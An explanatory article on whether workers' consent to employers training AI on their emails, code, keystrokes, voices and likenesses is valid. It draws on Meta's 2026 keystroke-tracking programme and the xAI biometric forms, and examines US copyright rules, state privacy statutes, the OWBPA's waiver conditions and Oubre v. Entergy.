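# Workers' consent to AI training on their work, and what makes it valid

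## What firms collect and what workers are asked to sign

Workers' consent to AI training is their agreement, real or presumed, to let an employer train AI models on what they write, say and do at work. Firms collect two kinds of material. Work product is what employees make in the job, such as code, emails, documents and recorded calls. Activity data is the record of how they do it, such as keystrokes, clicks and screenshots. Firms want both because AI agents, which carry out office tasks on a computer with little supervision, improve with examples of people doing those tasks, and the public internet holds few such examples. A training clause is a term in a policy or contract that lets a firm use either kind for training. As with other workplace consent, judges, regulators and scholars disagree about when agreement to such a clause is voluntary, because the firm asking for it also pays the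 worker's wages.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The best-documented case is at Meta. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in April 2026 the company told staff, in an internal channel of its Superintelligence Labs AI team, that it was installing tracking software on the work computers of its US employees. The software, part of a programme called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), logged mouse movements, click locations and keystrokes, and took periodic screenshots for context. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, it covered full-time and contingent workers, on company devices but not on phones, and ran in a list of approved applications that included Gmail, Google Chat, Meta's in-house AI assistant and the code editor VS Code. Meta said it would use the data only for training and not to evaluate anyone.

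The company's reason was that its models still had trouble with dropdown menus, keyboard shortcuts and moving between windows. In leaked audio of a staff meeting on 30 April, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also said that Meta's employees were on average considerably more intelligent than the people a company could otherwise get for such tasks, and that models learn "from watching really smart people do things."

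A pop-up on each laptop asked the employee to enable the tool, but Meta had provided no way to decline. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, answered "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." He suggested that employees worried about Gmail not check personal email at work. heise online's *After protests* reports that some staff kept ignoring the prompt and others found ways to disable the program in their device settings. Meta did not run MCI in Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and worker protections there. HRKatha points out that the software still captured the exchange when a US employee with the tool switched on wrote to a colleague abroad. The colleague had not seen a pop-up. Meta says it anonymised the data.

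In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Employees linked the layoffs to the data collection. In May the company set up a new engineering team to build AI tools from the MCI data, and staff who volunteered for it escaped that month's cuts, according to New York Times reporting that Common Dreams summarised. A petition to Zuckerberg, *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, calls the collection "intrusive, coercive, non-consensual" and accuses Meta of giving executives an opt-out that it denied to everyone else. Flyers in US offices cited the National Labor Relations Act, which protects American employees who organise to improve their working conditions, and some UK staff began a union drive, according to TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software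 days before mass layoffs* (2026).

In June, Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Avoiding capture for an eight-hour day would have taken sixteen pauses, if the software allowed that many. A few groups could also request a full exemption. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) lists remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handle sensitive information, and people who cannot easily keep a laptop on its charger. The list does not include employees who simply did not want to take part.

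Meta paused the programme on 22 June after an employee reported that data from the tool was open to the whole company. The exposed material included private conversations and performance data and, by one employee's account, personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz had raised concerns in May that the tool reached further than staff had been told and that Meta was not encrypting the data it gathered. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had improperly opened the data.

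In July, 26 employees whom Meta had selected for layoffs sued the company. They claim that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly from keystroke and activity-monitoring data, and that its scoring penalised people on medical or family leave, as Ortutay and Olson reported in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (2026). They also say Meta collected more data than it had announced, including browser history and in some cases voice, video and location data, according to HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. If they are right, Meta used activity data for a purpose it had ruled out when it introduced MCI. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions. Judge William Orrick declined to block the dismissals, saying the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened," as Euronext reported. In August he said that private arbitration was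 probably the better place for their claims, according to Miller's *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (2026). The allegation remains unproven, and the public may never learn whether it is true.

By mid-September MCI was still on hold and the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, or a little over 2 percent of the staff Meta had before the layoffs. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta had not explained whether it trained any model on the recordings, and that it had indicated participation would be optional if the programme came back. An optional MCI would be kinder to staff but harder to judge legally. A mandatory programme does not rely on workers' agreement, so the dispute is about whether the employer may impose it, but an optional one requires someone to decide whether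 workers agreed freely.

### When a firm may ask

A firm can seek a worker's agreement when it hires them, while they work there, or when they leave. After the firm has closed, whoever takes over its assets can seek it. The worker's position is different in each case.

At hiring, workers receive the request for consent along with other paperwork. The sample employment terms that SHRM, the American human resources association, offers to employers open with the words "In consideration of my employment," which makes the job what the worker gets in exchange for agreeing to the terms. In an employee agreement from a 2024 filing on CapEdge, a site that hosts US company filings, the employee consents to the recording of his or her photograph, name, voice and signature. The drafters were not writing about AI, but a firm might one day try to apply the clause to a voice model. New hires tend to feel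 the effect of such terms only years later. HR Grapevine (2026) notes that Meta staff must sign an arbitration agreement with a class-action waiver, which is why the 26 plaintiffs have to pursue their claims individually.

Workers who are asked during the job already depend on the salary, and the firm can present the request as part of the work. Elon Musk's AI company xAI did something close to this in April 2025. A company lawyer told a group of employees that xAI needed biometric data from staff to train avatars that users of its chatbot Grok could talk to. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* reports that the employees signed a form granting the company a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free" licence to copy and share their likenesses. Several of them asked whether they could withdraw permission. A later notice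 described making the recordings as a job requirement, according to Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's investigation. xAI denies that it forced anyone.

Departing employees are usually asked to sign a separation agreement. FindLaw describes it as a contract on the terms of departure in which the employee typically agrees not to sue over the employment, often in return for severance pay. *Court rules Meta's mass layoff severance agreements were illegal* reports that Meta offered one to 7,511 US employees in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, and that Andrew Gollin, an administrative law judge at the National Labor Relations Board, later found its confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unlawful. Firms also use these agreements to add new duties. In a 2022 agreement on CapEdge, the departing employee reaffirms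 an earlier transfer of intellectual property to the employer and, for further consideration, accepts a six-month ban on competing work.

A separation agreement could easily include a training clause, but it is much less certain whether firms have started to add them. No confirmed example appears to be public as of early December 2026. That is weak evidence that none exists, because confidentiality clauses are common in these contracts and people who have signed one do not post it online. In November 2026 Bored Panda's *AI Clone Replaces Employee* (2026) retold an anonymous Reddit post whose writer said they had recorded a library of training videos and then found an AI instructor with their face and voice. The writer said they had since lost the job, and that the employer would pay severance only in return for the rights to their likeness. Nobody has verified the account, and it was posted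 on PickAorB, a forum where users ask strangers to choose between two options, which is a reason for some caution.

If the story is true, the clause might not be enforceable everywhere. Slides by the law firm FKKS (2026) explain when laws like California's make a contract term on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or appearance) unenforceable. Broadly, such a term fails when the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement covering replicas. These laws don't protect a programmer whose code or keystrokes are used to train a model, because they cover only voices and appearance.

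Some firms do not ask departing staff for consent. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Li Yao, a Chinese video editor, discovered after resigning that her former employer was running advertisements with an AI clone of her voice, made without her permission.

After an employer closes, its emails and chat logs can be sold as assets, as Spirit Airlines' data was. Staff wrote those messages to run the business. By the time a buyer wants them for AI training, the workers have no job to protect, but they also have no employer to bargain with and may not hear about the sale.

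### What a signature does

Five legal ideas recur in these documents, and people often run them together.

Employment is at will by default in every U.S. state except Montana, meaning either side may end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract forbids the reason. An employer can therefore usually dismiss a worker who refuses a new policy. British and German law protect most established employees against dismissal without a fair reason, so refusing is less risky there.

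A waiver, or release, is a signed promise to give up a legal right or claim, usually over something that has already happened. An employee who takes severance and promises in writing not to sue for discrimination has signed one.

A promise is usually not binding unless each side gives something of value, called consideration. At hiring, the job itself counts as the firm's consideration. When a firm asks for a new promise during employment, some US courts accept continued employment as enough, while others require something new, such as a bonus or a promotion. At separation, the firm has to offer more than it already owes, so a final pay cheque for days already worked is not enough.

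A licence is permission to use something that belongs to somebody else. The licence in the xAI form is perpetual, meaning it never ends; sub-licensable, meaning xAI may pass the permission on to other companies; and royalty-free, meaning the employee receives no further payment for further use. An American firm needs no licence for most work product because it usually owns the work from the start, but this does not apply to faces, voices and material from outside the job.

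Consent to data processing is permission to handle information about an identifiable person, and it falls under privacy law rather than contract law. Under EU data protection law, it is valid only if freely given, which requires a real choice to refuse or withdraw without detriment. The person may withdraw it at any time, which a contractual promise does not normally allow.

One signature can do several of these things at once. If the Reddit post is accurate and the writer signs, they would release any claims over the dismissal, license their face and voice for future use, and record consent to the processing of their biometric data, all for a single sum. A court could uphold the release and reject the consent. Gollin's ruling also dealt with particular terms, ordering Meta to remove the offending clauses and notify the affected employees. The validity of each term therefore often needs to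 be judged separately.

### The cost of saying no

Power asymmetry here means that an employer can harm a worker more by ending the relationship than the worker can harm the employer. The clearest way to measure it is to compare what each side would lose if the worker refused. If one Meta engineer had refused the pop-up, the company would have lost the clicks of one person among tens of thousands. The engineer could have lost much more. Lawyers for the 26 plaintiffs listed what workers lose when Meta dismisses them: salary, subsidised health cover in the middle of pregnancy or treatment, unvested shares and, for some, their immigration status. That difference can pressure a worker even if no manager makes a threat, especially in a week when the company has announced 8,000 layoffs.

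What a worker loses by refusing to sign depends on when the firm asks. An applicant loses a job they don't yet have, and may have other offers. A current employee risks income their household already relies on. A departing employee gives up only the severance, but has rent due and no salary coming in. A worker with savings and another offer can refuse at any of these points, so the firm's advantage varies in degree, even between colleagues.

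Arguments about consent at work also go wrong when they treat three separate questions as one: whether the worker understood what the firm would take and how it would use it, whether the worker could refuse without serious loss, and whether the worker got something reasonable in return. Meta's programme does badly on all three, given the concerns about its undisclosed reach, Bosworth's reply on opting out, and the absence of any reported payment for the data. But the answers often differ. The xAI employees heard the plan from a company lawyer and could read the word "perpetual", so their complaint is mainly about whether they could refuse. A well-paid volunteer who never learns that the firm may sell his recordings could refuse, and may have been paid fairly for what he thought he was giving, but he did not understand the deal. Someone who understands a severance offer and could afford to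 turn it down may still accept an unfair exchange, such as a week's pay for the use of their voice. More time to read would help the volunteer, if the documents disclosed the possible sale, but it would do very little for the engineer with the pop-up.

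## The view that the employer owns the work and notice is enough

Many employers would say that an engineer faced with such a pop-up has nothing to consent to. The company pays for her work, owns the laptop she uses, holds the copyright in what she writes and owes its clients confidentiality. On this view, it may train a model on that material just as it may search the material, back it up or pass it to her successor. It should tell her, and some statutes require it to, but it does not need her agreement. Bosworth's remark about the "work provided laptop" expressed this view briefly. Many law firms that advise employers share it, and courts often reach the same result by applying ordinary rules of property and contract.

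The best argument for this view is that a large company's documents have many authors. A sales proposal may pass through fifteen people, some of whom left years ago. If each of them could veto a new use, the company could not safely put its archive into a search tool, let alone train a model on it. Firms already reuse old work in ways its writers never foresaw. Few people think a law firm must ask a former associate before copying a clause from a contract she drafted, because her salary paid for that. The firm also bears most of the loss when something goes wrong. If a model leaks a client's secrets, the client will sue the firm rather than the employee who typed them, so it seems reasonable that the firm should decide.

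### Who owns what an employee writes

Copyright normally belongs first to the person who created the work, but US law treats the employer as both the author and the owner of a "work made for hire". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire*, this covers anything an employee creates within the scope of the job. It also covers nine kinds of commissioned work, such as translations and tests, if both sides sign a document calling the piece a work made for hire. Congress did not define "scope of employment", and in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reed* (1989) the Supreme Court told judges to use the general law of agency. They therefore consider who supplied the tools and the workspace, how the firm paid, and whether the task was among the person's usual duties.

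An email to a customer about a late delivery easily meets the test for a work made for hire. Under the U.S. Code's *Ownership of copyright*, the employer owns the copyright in such work unless both sides sign a written agreement that says otherwise. A training clause covering it therefore gives the firm no rights it lacked, and an engineer who refuses to sign one withholds nothing. She also keeps no interest in the work. Authors who sign away a copyright can sometimes cancel the transfer later, but not for works made for hire. The Ninth Circuit's notes to its model jury instructions cite *Warren v. Fox Family Worldwide* (2003), in which even a contractual right to royalties did not give the creator a share of the ownership.

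The rule is much weaker for freelancers. Software is not one of the nine categories, so a firm that hires an independent programmer usually needs a signed transfer or licence. The rule also varies abroad. British law makes the employer the first owner of copyright in what employees make as part of their job. In Germany the employee remains the author, and the employer receives rights of use whose extent depends on the contract and its purpose. For software, however, the German employer exercises the economic rights unless the parties agree otherwise.

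### California's two rules

California employers have a second, broader claim. Section 2860, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, gives the employer "everything which an employee acquires by virtue of his employment" except pay, even if the employee acquires it after leaving. It is not limited to creative works, so a firm could cite it for customer lists, call recordings and perhaps click logs.

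Employers commonly require staff to assign their inventions, meaning to transfer ownership of them. Under section 2870, as reproduced by FindLaw, such a term cannot cover an invention that an employee developed entirely on her own time without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. This protection does not apply if the invention relates to the employer's business or research, or results from work she did for the employer. A term that claims more than the section allows is unenforceable, even if she signed it. The employer must tell her about the limit in writing when she signs, but Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2872* puts the burden of proof on an employee who relies on the limit.

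Another California statute, section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code, voids contracts that stop people from practising a lawful trade. The Federal Circuit (2020) applied both provisions in a dispute between the company Whitewater and its former employee Alleshouse, whose agreement assigned the company inventions he made after he left. According to Manatt's *California Law*, the court held the assignment invalid and Whitewater did not get the patents.

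Under these rules, a signed contract does not settle every question of ownership in California, which weakens the view that the contract is decisive. Employers can fairly reply that the rules protect only a small category of work, far removed from the office. They do not protect anything recorded on a company laptop. Section 2870 also concerns inventions, while a training clause usually gives permission to use data. The section might not cover a clause that claimed an employee's private recordings for training, although a court could well apply similar reasoning.

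California's Section 16600 bans restraints on work, so a firm cannot stop a departing engineer from taking her general skill to a competitor. But if the firm has trained an agent on two years of her screen recordings, it keeps a working copy of some of that skill. The law was not written for this and probably does not prevent it, since she is still free to work.

### What the notice laws require

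According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, intercepting other people's communications without court approval is a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, unless one party has consented beforehand. Federal law therefore permits a private firm to capture both sides when an employee who has accepted monitoring writes to a colleague who has not, unless the firm does so for a criminal or tortious purpose. Some states, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree. This is one reason Littler, a law firm that represents employers, considers wiretap law the greatest legal risk in using AI note-takers.

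Consent may also be implied. The Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived guide for prosecutors, accepts implied consent where the interception is for institutional or personal protection, captures no more than that protection requires, and follows notice to a party. A bank recording its trading desk fits these conditions fairly well. Collecting data to train AI fits them much less well, because its purpose is not protection and firms usually want as much training data as they can get.

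Employers can replace implied consent with a signed acknowledgment, as lawyers recommend. In advice published on Mondaq, Deena Merlen, a partner at the law firm RPJ, suggests a written policy, advance notice and an acknowledgment that staff should expect no privacy on company devices. Epstein Becker Green notes that some firms already give notice to limit privacy claims. Employers can also argue that using old emails does not involve intercepting them. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court held that an insurer that searched an agent's stored email on its own server had not intercepted anything, and that the separate statute on stored messages exempted it as the provider of the system. A firm that trains on its archive is therefore safer under federal law than one that logs keystrokes as people type.

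A few states explicitly require notice. In New York, a private employer that monitors calls, email or internet use must tell new hires in writing, obtain their acknowledgment and post the notice where staff can see it, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law* adds that Connecticut and Delaware have similar statutes, and that New York exempts certain processes for managing email and internet traffic. That exemption covers only system maintenance and protection, so a firm recording browsers to train a model could not use it. The statute's model wording warns employees that the firm may monitor them at any time and by any lawful means, but it does not include the purpose. A New York employee could sign the notice in 2022, learn four years later that her messages had trained an agent, and find that her employer had fully complied with the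 statute. If the employer had not complied, the attorney general could seek at most $500 for a first offence.

*Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) describes a reasonableness test in which courts weigh notice, the scope of the monitoring, and whether the monitoring is proportionate to the employer's reason for it. But the article also notes that the federal exceptions are broad enough to leave much AI-driven monitoring outside meaningful regulation.

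### California's privacy rules on training

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since January 2023. Workers may ask what personal data the firm holds, correct it, request its deletion and opt out of its sale, but they have no general right to stop their own employer from training on it. Rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) brought into force on 1 January also require firms to complete a risk assessment before they start certain kinds of processing.

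The list covers training in only two cases. A firm must assess the risks if it uses personal data to train a tool that will make significant decisions about people, such as hiring or dismissal, largely without human involvement. It must also assess them if it uses personal data to train facial recognition, emotion recognition or similar technology. Francis and Gluck explain in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) that fine-tuning counts as training. Training an agent on employees' clicks so that it learns to use dropdown menus falls under neither case.

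Earlier drafts of the rules also covered "artificial intelligence" as a separate category, which the California Privacy Protection Agency removed after critics argued that the agency was exceeding its powers. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, complained that parts of the draft had no basis in the statute and resembled laws written to regulate a technology. In response to concerns about the deletion, the agency said the rules can still apply to personal information processed by AI.

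Other items on the list may cover a programme like Meta's. Selling personal data triggers an assessment, and so does processing sensitive data. The statute counts the contents of a person's email as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient, so screenshots of a private inbox would probably qualify. Using automated systems to infer an employee's performance from systematic observation also triggers an assessment, and the 26 plaintiffs allege something close to that.

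The stated goal of a required assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. One harm the firm may consider is "requiring consumers to consent to processing when such consent cannot be freely given". The example given is a deceptive interface design, and it is unclear whether fear for one's job also counts. The firm does the weighing itself, and although it must involve the employees who run the processing, it may choose whether to consult those whose data it uses. Francis and Gluck point out that the harms need not appear in the report that regulators can demand, and that the firm's regular filings consist of counts and similar metadata. A manager could identify coercion as a risk, decide that the benefits outweigh it, and carry on without a regulator ever reading the reasoning. An employer would say that this is about the right amount of regulation,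 since the firm has to think before it collects data but individual employees don't get a veto.

### The Illinois release

Illinois sets a stricter standard for collecting fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* requires a private firm to tell people in writing that it is collecting such data, give the specific purpose and duration, and obtain a written release. In employment, the act defines a written release as "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment."

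Illinois's biometric privacy law is the best statutory support for the employer's view. It is one of the toughest such laws in the country, and the lawmakers who wrote it expressly considered the workplace and let employers require a signed release as a condition of employment. Anyone who argues that such a release can never be valid has to explain why the lawmakers were wrong.

The release covers only the specific purpose given in the notice, so a release for a fingerprint time clock would not cover a talking avatar. The firm must destroy the data once that purpose is satisfied or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. A perpetual licence like xAI's is hard to reconcile with that deadline. The act also forbids a firm to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the data. This ban has no exception for consent, although the act's next paragraph,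 on disclosure, does. It is less clear whether a company profits from a voiceprint by selling a model trained on it. Violations cost $1,000 if negligent and $5,000 if reckless or intentional, and since 2024 a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. The act excludes photographs and writing samples from its definition of biometric identifiers, and the definition does not list keystrokes.

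### Staying in the job as the price of a promise

Consideration matters only for what the firm does not already own, such as a worker's face, voice or side project. A firm might ask for one of these during the job and offer only continued employment in return. State courts are split on whether continued employment is enough consideration, mostly in cases about agreements not to compete.

State courts disagree about whether keeping a worker employed is enough to make new terms binding. In *Runzheimer International v. Friedlen* (2015), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that it is, reasoning that an employer that may dismiss someone at will gives up something real by not doing so. The court added that a worker dismissed straight after signing might have a claim for fraud. An Illinois appeals court required at least two years of continued work in *Fifield v. Premier Dealer Services* (2013), and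 Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Socko v. Mid-Atlantic Systems* (2015) that staying on was not enough. The California Supreme Court held in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that employees who stayed on after their employer changed a policy had accepted the change, and that their continued employment was the consideration for it. Sierra IP Law is more cautious, advising that an invention agreement made after hiring will probably need new payment to be enforceable.

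Judges distrust agreements not to compete because they keep people from earning a living. A training clause doesn't do this directly, so a court might accept continued employment as consideration more readily than in a non-compete case. But under the Wisconsin reasoning, the easier a worker is to dismiss, the more the firm supposedly gives by keeping them on, which is an uncomfortable result. The standard reply is that consideration only shows that a bargain took place, and judges have other doctrines for pressure and unfairness.

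### Where ownership runs out

Copyright is a poor basis for claiming activity data, because it protects original expression and a log of clicks is a record of facts. If the log is not a "work", the rule on works made for hire does not give it to the firm. Employers can answer that they don't need copyright, because no one else owns the log either and their own software produced it on their own machines. That answer seems right about property, but it leaves the firm relying on notice alone, and notices are often incomplete. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) cites an investigation by three universities that found common monitoring programs had passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

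The ownership argument is harder to apply to faces and voices. A company may own the copyright in a training video while the presenter keeps rights in her likeness, so permission to show the video is not permission to generate new videos of her. Employers usually respond by getting a signed release, and laws on digital replicas restrict some releases. But an employer who asks for a release has accepted that ownership was not enough, and then has to show that the worker signed voluntarily.

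The work-for-hire rule also doesn't cover personal messages, such as a note to one's doctor, because writing them isn't part of the job. Employers tell staff to use their own phones for these, and even Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, told the Associated Press that people should expect some monitoring on a work-issued machine. Telling staff to use their own phones is reasonable for holiday bookings, but less so for requests for medical leave or complaints about a manager, which employees often have to send through the company's systems.

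Emails also contain other people's information. The employer can fairly reply that an employee cannot consent on a client's behalf, so asking her would not protect the client. The firm still has to settle the use of that information with the client, even if it owns the email.

The view is hardest to defend when the firm sells the material. Stenlund (2026), reporting from Sweden in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, writes that technology companies now pay large sums for other firms' internal documents, emails and chats. Google paid $10 million for Spirit Airlines' data, which included tax forms and millions of emails. An employee's salary plausibly covers her employer's reuse of her messages, but it is a stretch to say it covers an unrelated company's use of her tax form. A firm's owner would reply that a bankrupt firm must sell what it has, and that the proceeds go to its creditors, who may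 include its staff.

American law mostly favors the employer. Bloomberg Government's *Will Companies Keep AI Models Fed With Employee Data?* identifies only the California and Illinois statutes as limits, and concludes that the law is unlikely to prevent most training on employee data. Mary Fosse, a Washington state representative who opposes the practice, said that nothing in her state stops employers from treating workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs" (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Her bill, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would prohibit such sales even when the firm has removed the names.

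## The view that fixed signing rules make a waiver valid

An employer that needs a worker's signature, whether to use her voice or to waive her right to sue, wants to know beforehand that the signature will hold up. Legislators can help by listing what the firm must do before she signs. If the firm skips a step, the waiver is invalid, and there is no need to examine how she felt about signing. The American model is the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 (OWBPA), which covers promises not to sue under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). The ADEA protects workers aged 40 and over at employers with at least 20 staff. The OWBPA predates AI training clauses, but it already shapes the separation agreements in which a departing worker might find one. People who want stricter rules on consent to AI training could copy much of it.

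### The conditions in the act

The act, now part of the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating an age waiver as knowing and voluntary unless "at a minimum" the agreement meets every condition on a list.

The agreement must be in language that the signer, or the average person eligible for the offer, can understand. FindLaw's *EEOC Issues Final Regulation on ADEA Releases* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, interprets this to mean that drafters should avoid complicated sentences where they can and must not mislead people or fail to inform them. A waiver worded for finance directors may therefore be invalid for a warehouse team.

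The waiver must also refer specifically to rights or claims under the ADEA, so a promise to release "all claims" is not enough. A worker may not know she has an age claim, and naming the statute gives her something to look up or ask about. This condition would be easier to apply to AI than the others. A rule requiring the words "train AI models" would prevent any firm from treating an old consent to voice recording as permission to build a voice model.

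The worker cannot give up claims that arise after she signs. If she loses her job in March, she can release her claim over the dismissal, but if the firm refuses to rehire her in June because of her age, she can still sue over the refusal. Without this condition an employer could buy permission to discriminate. The EEOC does accept promises to do something later, such as retiring on an agreed date. A training clause also concerns the future, and there is a separate dispute over whether it is more like the forbidden waiver or the permitted promise.

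In exchange for the waiver, the firm must give the worker something she was not already entitled to, so severance that the company's own plan promises her does not count. FindLaw's *EEOC Issues Regulations on Releases/Waivers of Age Discrimination Claims* explains that an employer also may not unlawfully remove an existing benefit and then offer it back in exchange for a waiver. The act sets no minimum payment, and an older worker is not necessarily entitled to more than a younger colleague, who has no federal age claim to give up. The act also does not require a separate payment for each promise. If a firm usually offers eight weeks' pay for a release, it could probably add a training clause without raising the sum, since the eight weeks already exceed what it owes.

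The employer must advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer before she signs. She must have at least 21 days to consider the offer, which gives her time to find a lawyer and work out whether she has a claim. After signing, she has 7 days to revoke, and the agreement does not take effect until that period ends. The revocation period protects a worker who signs in shock on the day of the meeting and later changes her mind.

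When the employer makes the offer to a group, the 21 days become 45. Two people are enough to make a group, according to FindLaw's *EEOC Issues Final Regulations Governing Waivers Of Rights And Claims Under ADEA*. The firm must also explain which part of the company the programme covers and how it decided who was eligible. It has to list the job titles and ages of the people it selected, and the ages of those it did not select in the same job classification or unit. A 58-year-old engineer can rarely tell on her own whether the firm chose her because of her age. If the list shows that her unit lost four engineers over 50 and kept six under 35, she has possible evidence of age discrimination to show a lawyer.

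The disclosure list is the only condition that helps the worker judge what her claim might be worth. The others give her time, a warning or a clear text, but she has to find out the rest herself. An equivalent for AI training might require the firm to disclose which models it plans to train and whether it plans to sell the data. That would address the case of the volunteer who never learns that his employer may sell his recordings.

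The rules are looser when a worker settles an age claim she has already taken to the EEOC or to court. She must be given only a reasonable time to consider the settlement, since she knows she has a claim and often has a lawyer.

### Who must prove what, and signing early

If a worker sues after signing a waiver, the employer will usually ask the court to dismiss the case because she gave up the right to bring it. The court then decides whether the waiver is valid before it looks at the discrimination claim, as the EEOC explains in its guide for employees. The employer has to prove that it met the conditions. In a 2000 rule, available on GovInfo, the EEOC described a valid waiver as an affirmative defence, meaning a point that the defendant must raise and prove. By contrast, ordinary contract law mostly requires a person who says she signed under duress to prove it.

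A worker may sign before the 21 or 45 days are up, but FindLaw's *New Guidance from the EEOC on Waiver of Rights and Claims* explains that the firm may not get her to do so by fraud, misrepresentation or a threat to withdraw or alter the offer, and may not give early signers different terms. The regulations do let the firm process payment sooner for early signers, which is a real inducement for a worker with rent due. Neither side can shorten the 7 days for revoking. The 21 or 45 days run from the employer's final offer, and a material change to the offer restarts them unless the two sides agree otherwise.

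The firm must therefore offer the 21 days, but the worker need not use any of them, and a quick signature can still bind her. Santiago (2026) reported in *TCS worker signed the severance deal, sued anyway* that an employee of TCS, the Indian IT services company, signed a severance deal within a week, initialled every page and then filed a class action, which a court blocked.

Because the act sets its conditions "at a minimum", a firm that meets them all may still not have a valid waiver. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Waivers of rights and claims under the ADEA* (2013), other facts, such as a material misstatement by the employer, can bear on whether the signer knew what she was doing and chose it. Strictly, then, the act supports only the weaker view that breaking fixed rules makes a waiver invalid, not the view that following them makes it valid. In practice the gap is fairly narrow,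 because a worker who received every required notice and the full time to decide will usually need to point to something definite, such as a lie or a threat, to challenge the waiver.

### *Oubre v. Entergy*

In 1998 the Supreme Court decided how strictly to apply the list. Dolores Oubre was a scheduler at a Louisiana power plant run by Entergy Operations. After a poor performance review, her supervisor told her that she could improve or accept a severance offer. Quimbee's *Oubre v. Entergy Operations, Inc* reports that she had 14 days to decide and spoke with lawyers before she accepted. She signed a release of all claims against the company and received $6,258 in instalments.

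In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations, Inc.* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court found three defects in the release Oubre had signed. Entergy gave her less than the 21 days to consider it that the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act required, and did not give her 7 days to change her mind after signing. The release also did not mention claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act.

After receiving the last payment, Oubre complained to the EEOC that Entergy had forced her out because of her age. The agency dismissed her charge on the merits but issued the letter that allowed her to sue, according to FindLaw's *Waiver And Release Does Not Prevent ADEA Claim*. She did not return the money or offer to. The trial court ruled for Entergy under ratification, a principle of ordinary contract law that a person who discovers a defect in a contract but keeps the benefits has accepted the contract despite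 the defect. A related principle, tender-back, requires the person to return what they received before challenging the contract. The appeals court agreed with the trial court.

Oubre's lawyer told the justices that applying these principles would "in all practical purpose render the act meaningless", according to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript. The federal government and the EEOC supported her. In a brief published by the Justice Department, they argued from the act's text and structure that keeping severance pay could not make a release valid if it failed the statutory conditions.

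The Court agreed by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion held that a release cannot bar an age claim if it does not comply with the act, even if the worker keeps the money. He also reasoned that people who have just lost a job will often have spent their severance by the time they learn that the release was defective. If they had to repay it before suing, few could, and employers might risk ignoring the act. The dissenters thought that Congress would have needed to be clearer to displace such well-established contract rules.

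Oubre could therefore keep the $6,258 and still sue, but the Court decided only that the release did not cover her age claim. It left open whether the release was valid for her other claims and whether Entergy could later recover some of the money. Under the EEOC's later rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Waivers of rights and claims* (2014), a worker need not return anything before she challenges an age waiver. If she wins, the court may deduct what the employer paid her from her award, up to the full amount of the award.

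Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that the defective release was voidable rather than void, like a contract with a child. This meant the worker could cancel it or keep it, but the employer could not use its own mistake as an excuse to stop paying.

Oubre's case is awkward for anyone who thinks signing rules exist to find out whether a person agreed freely. She had two weeks and legal advice, and nothing in the account suggests that she misunderstood the word "release". A judge who considered her state of mind might well have found that she knew what she was doing. She won because Entergy's form was defective. Defenders of fixed rules accept such results as a drawback of having them. Entergy wrote the document and could easily have added a sentence about the ADEA and waited another week. If courts forgave such mistakes whenever the worker seemed well informed, every case would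 again depend on what the worker knew, and employers would have less reason to get the form right.

### How the rules have spread to New York and elsewhere

State legislators have borrowed the design for other kinds of agreement. Illinois has signing conditions in its Workplace Transparency Act, and California has a rule of five business days. In New York, a firm that wants a confidentiality term when settling a discrimination, harassment or retaliation claim must give the worker 21 days to consider and 7 to revoke. Confidentiality must also be the complainant's preference, and the agreement must record this, according to Mondaq's *New York Lawmakers Consider Progressive Reforms to Severance Agreements*.

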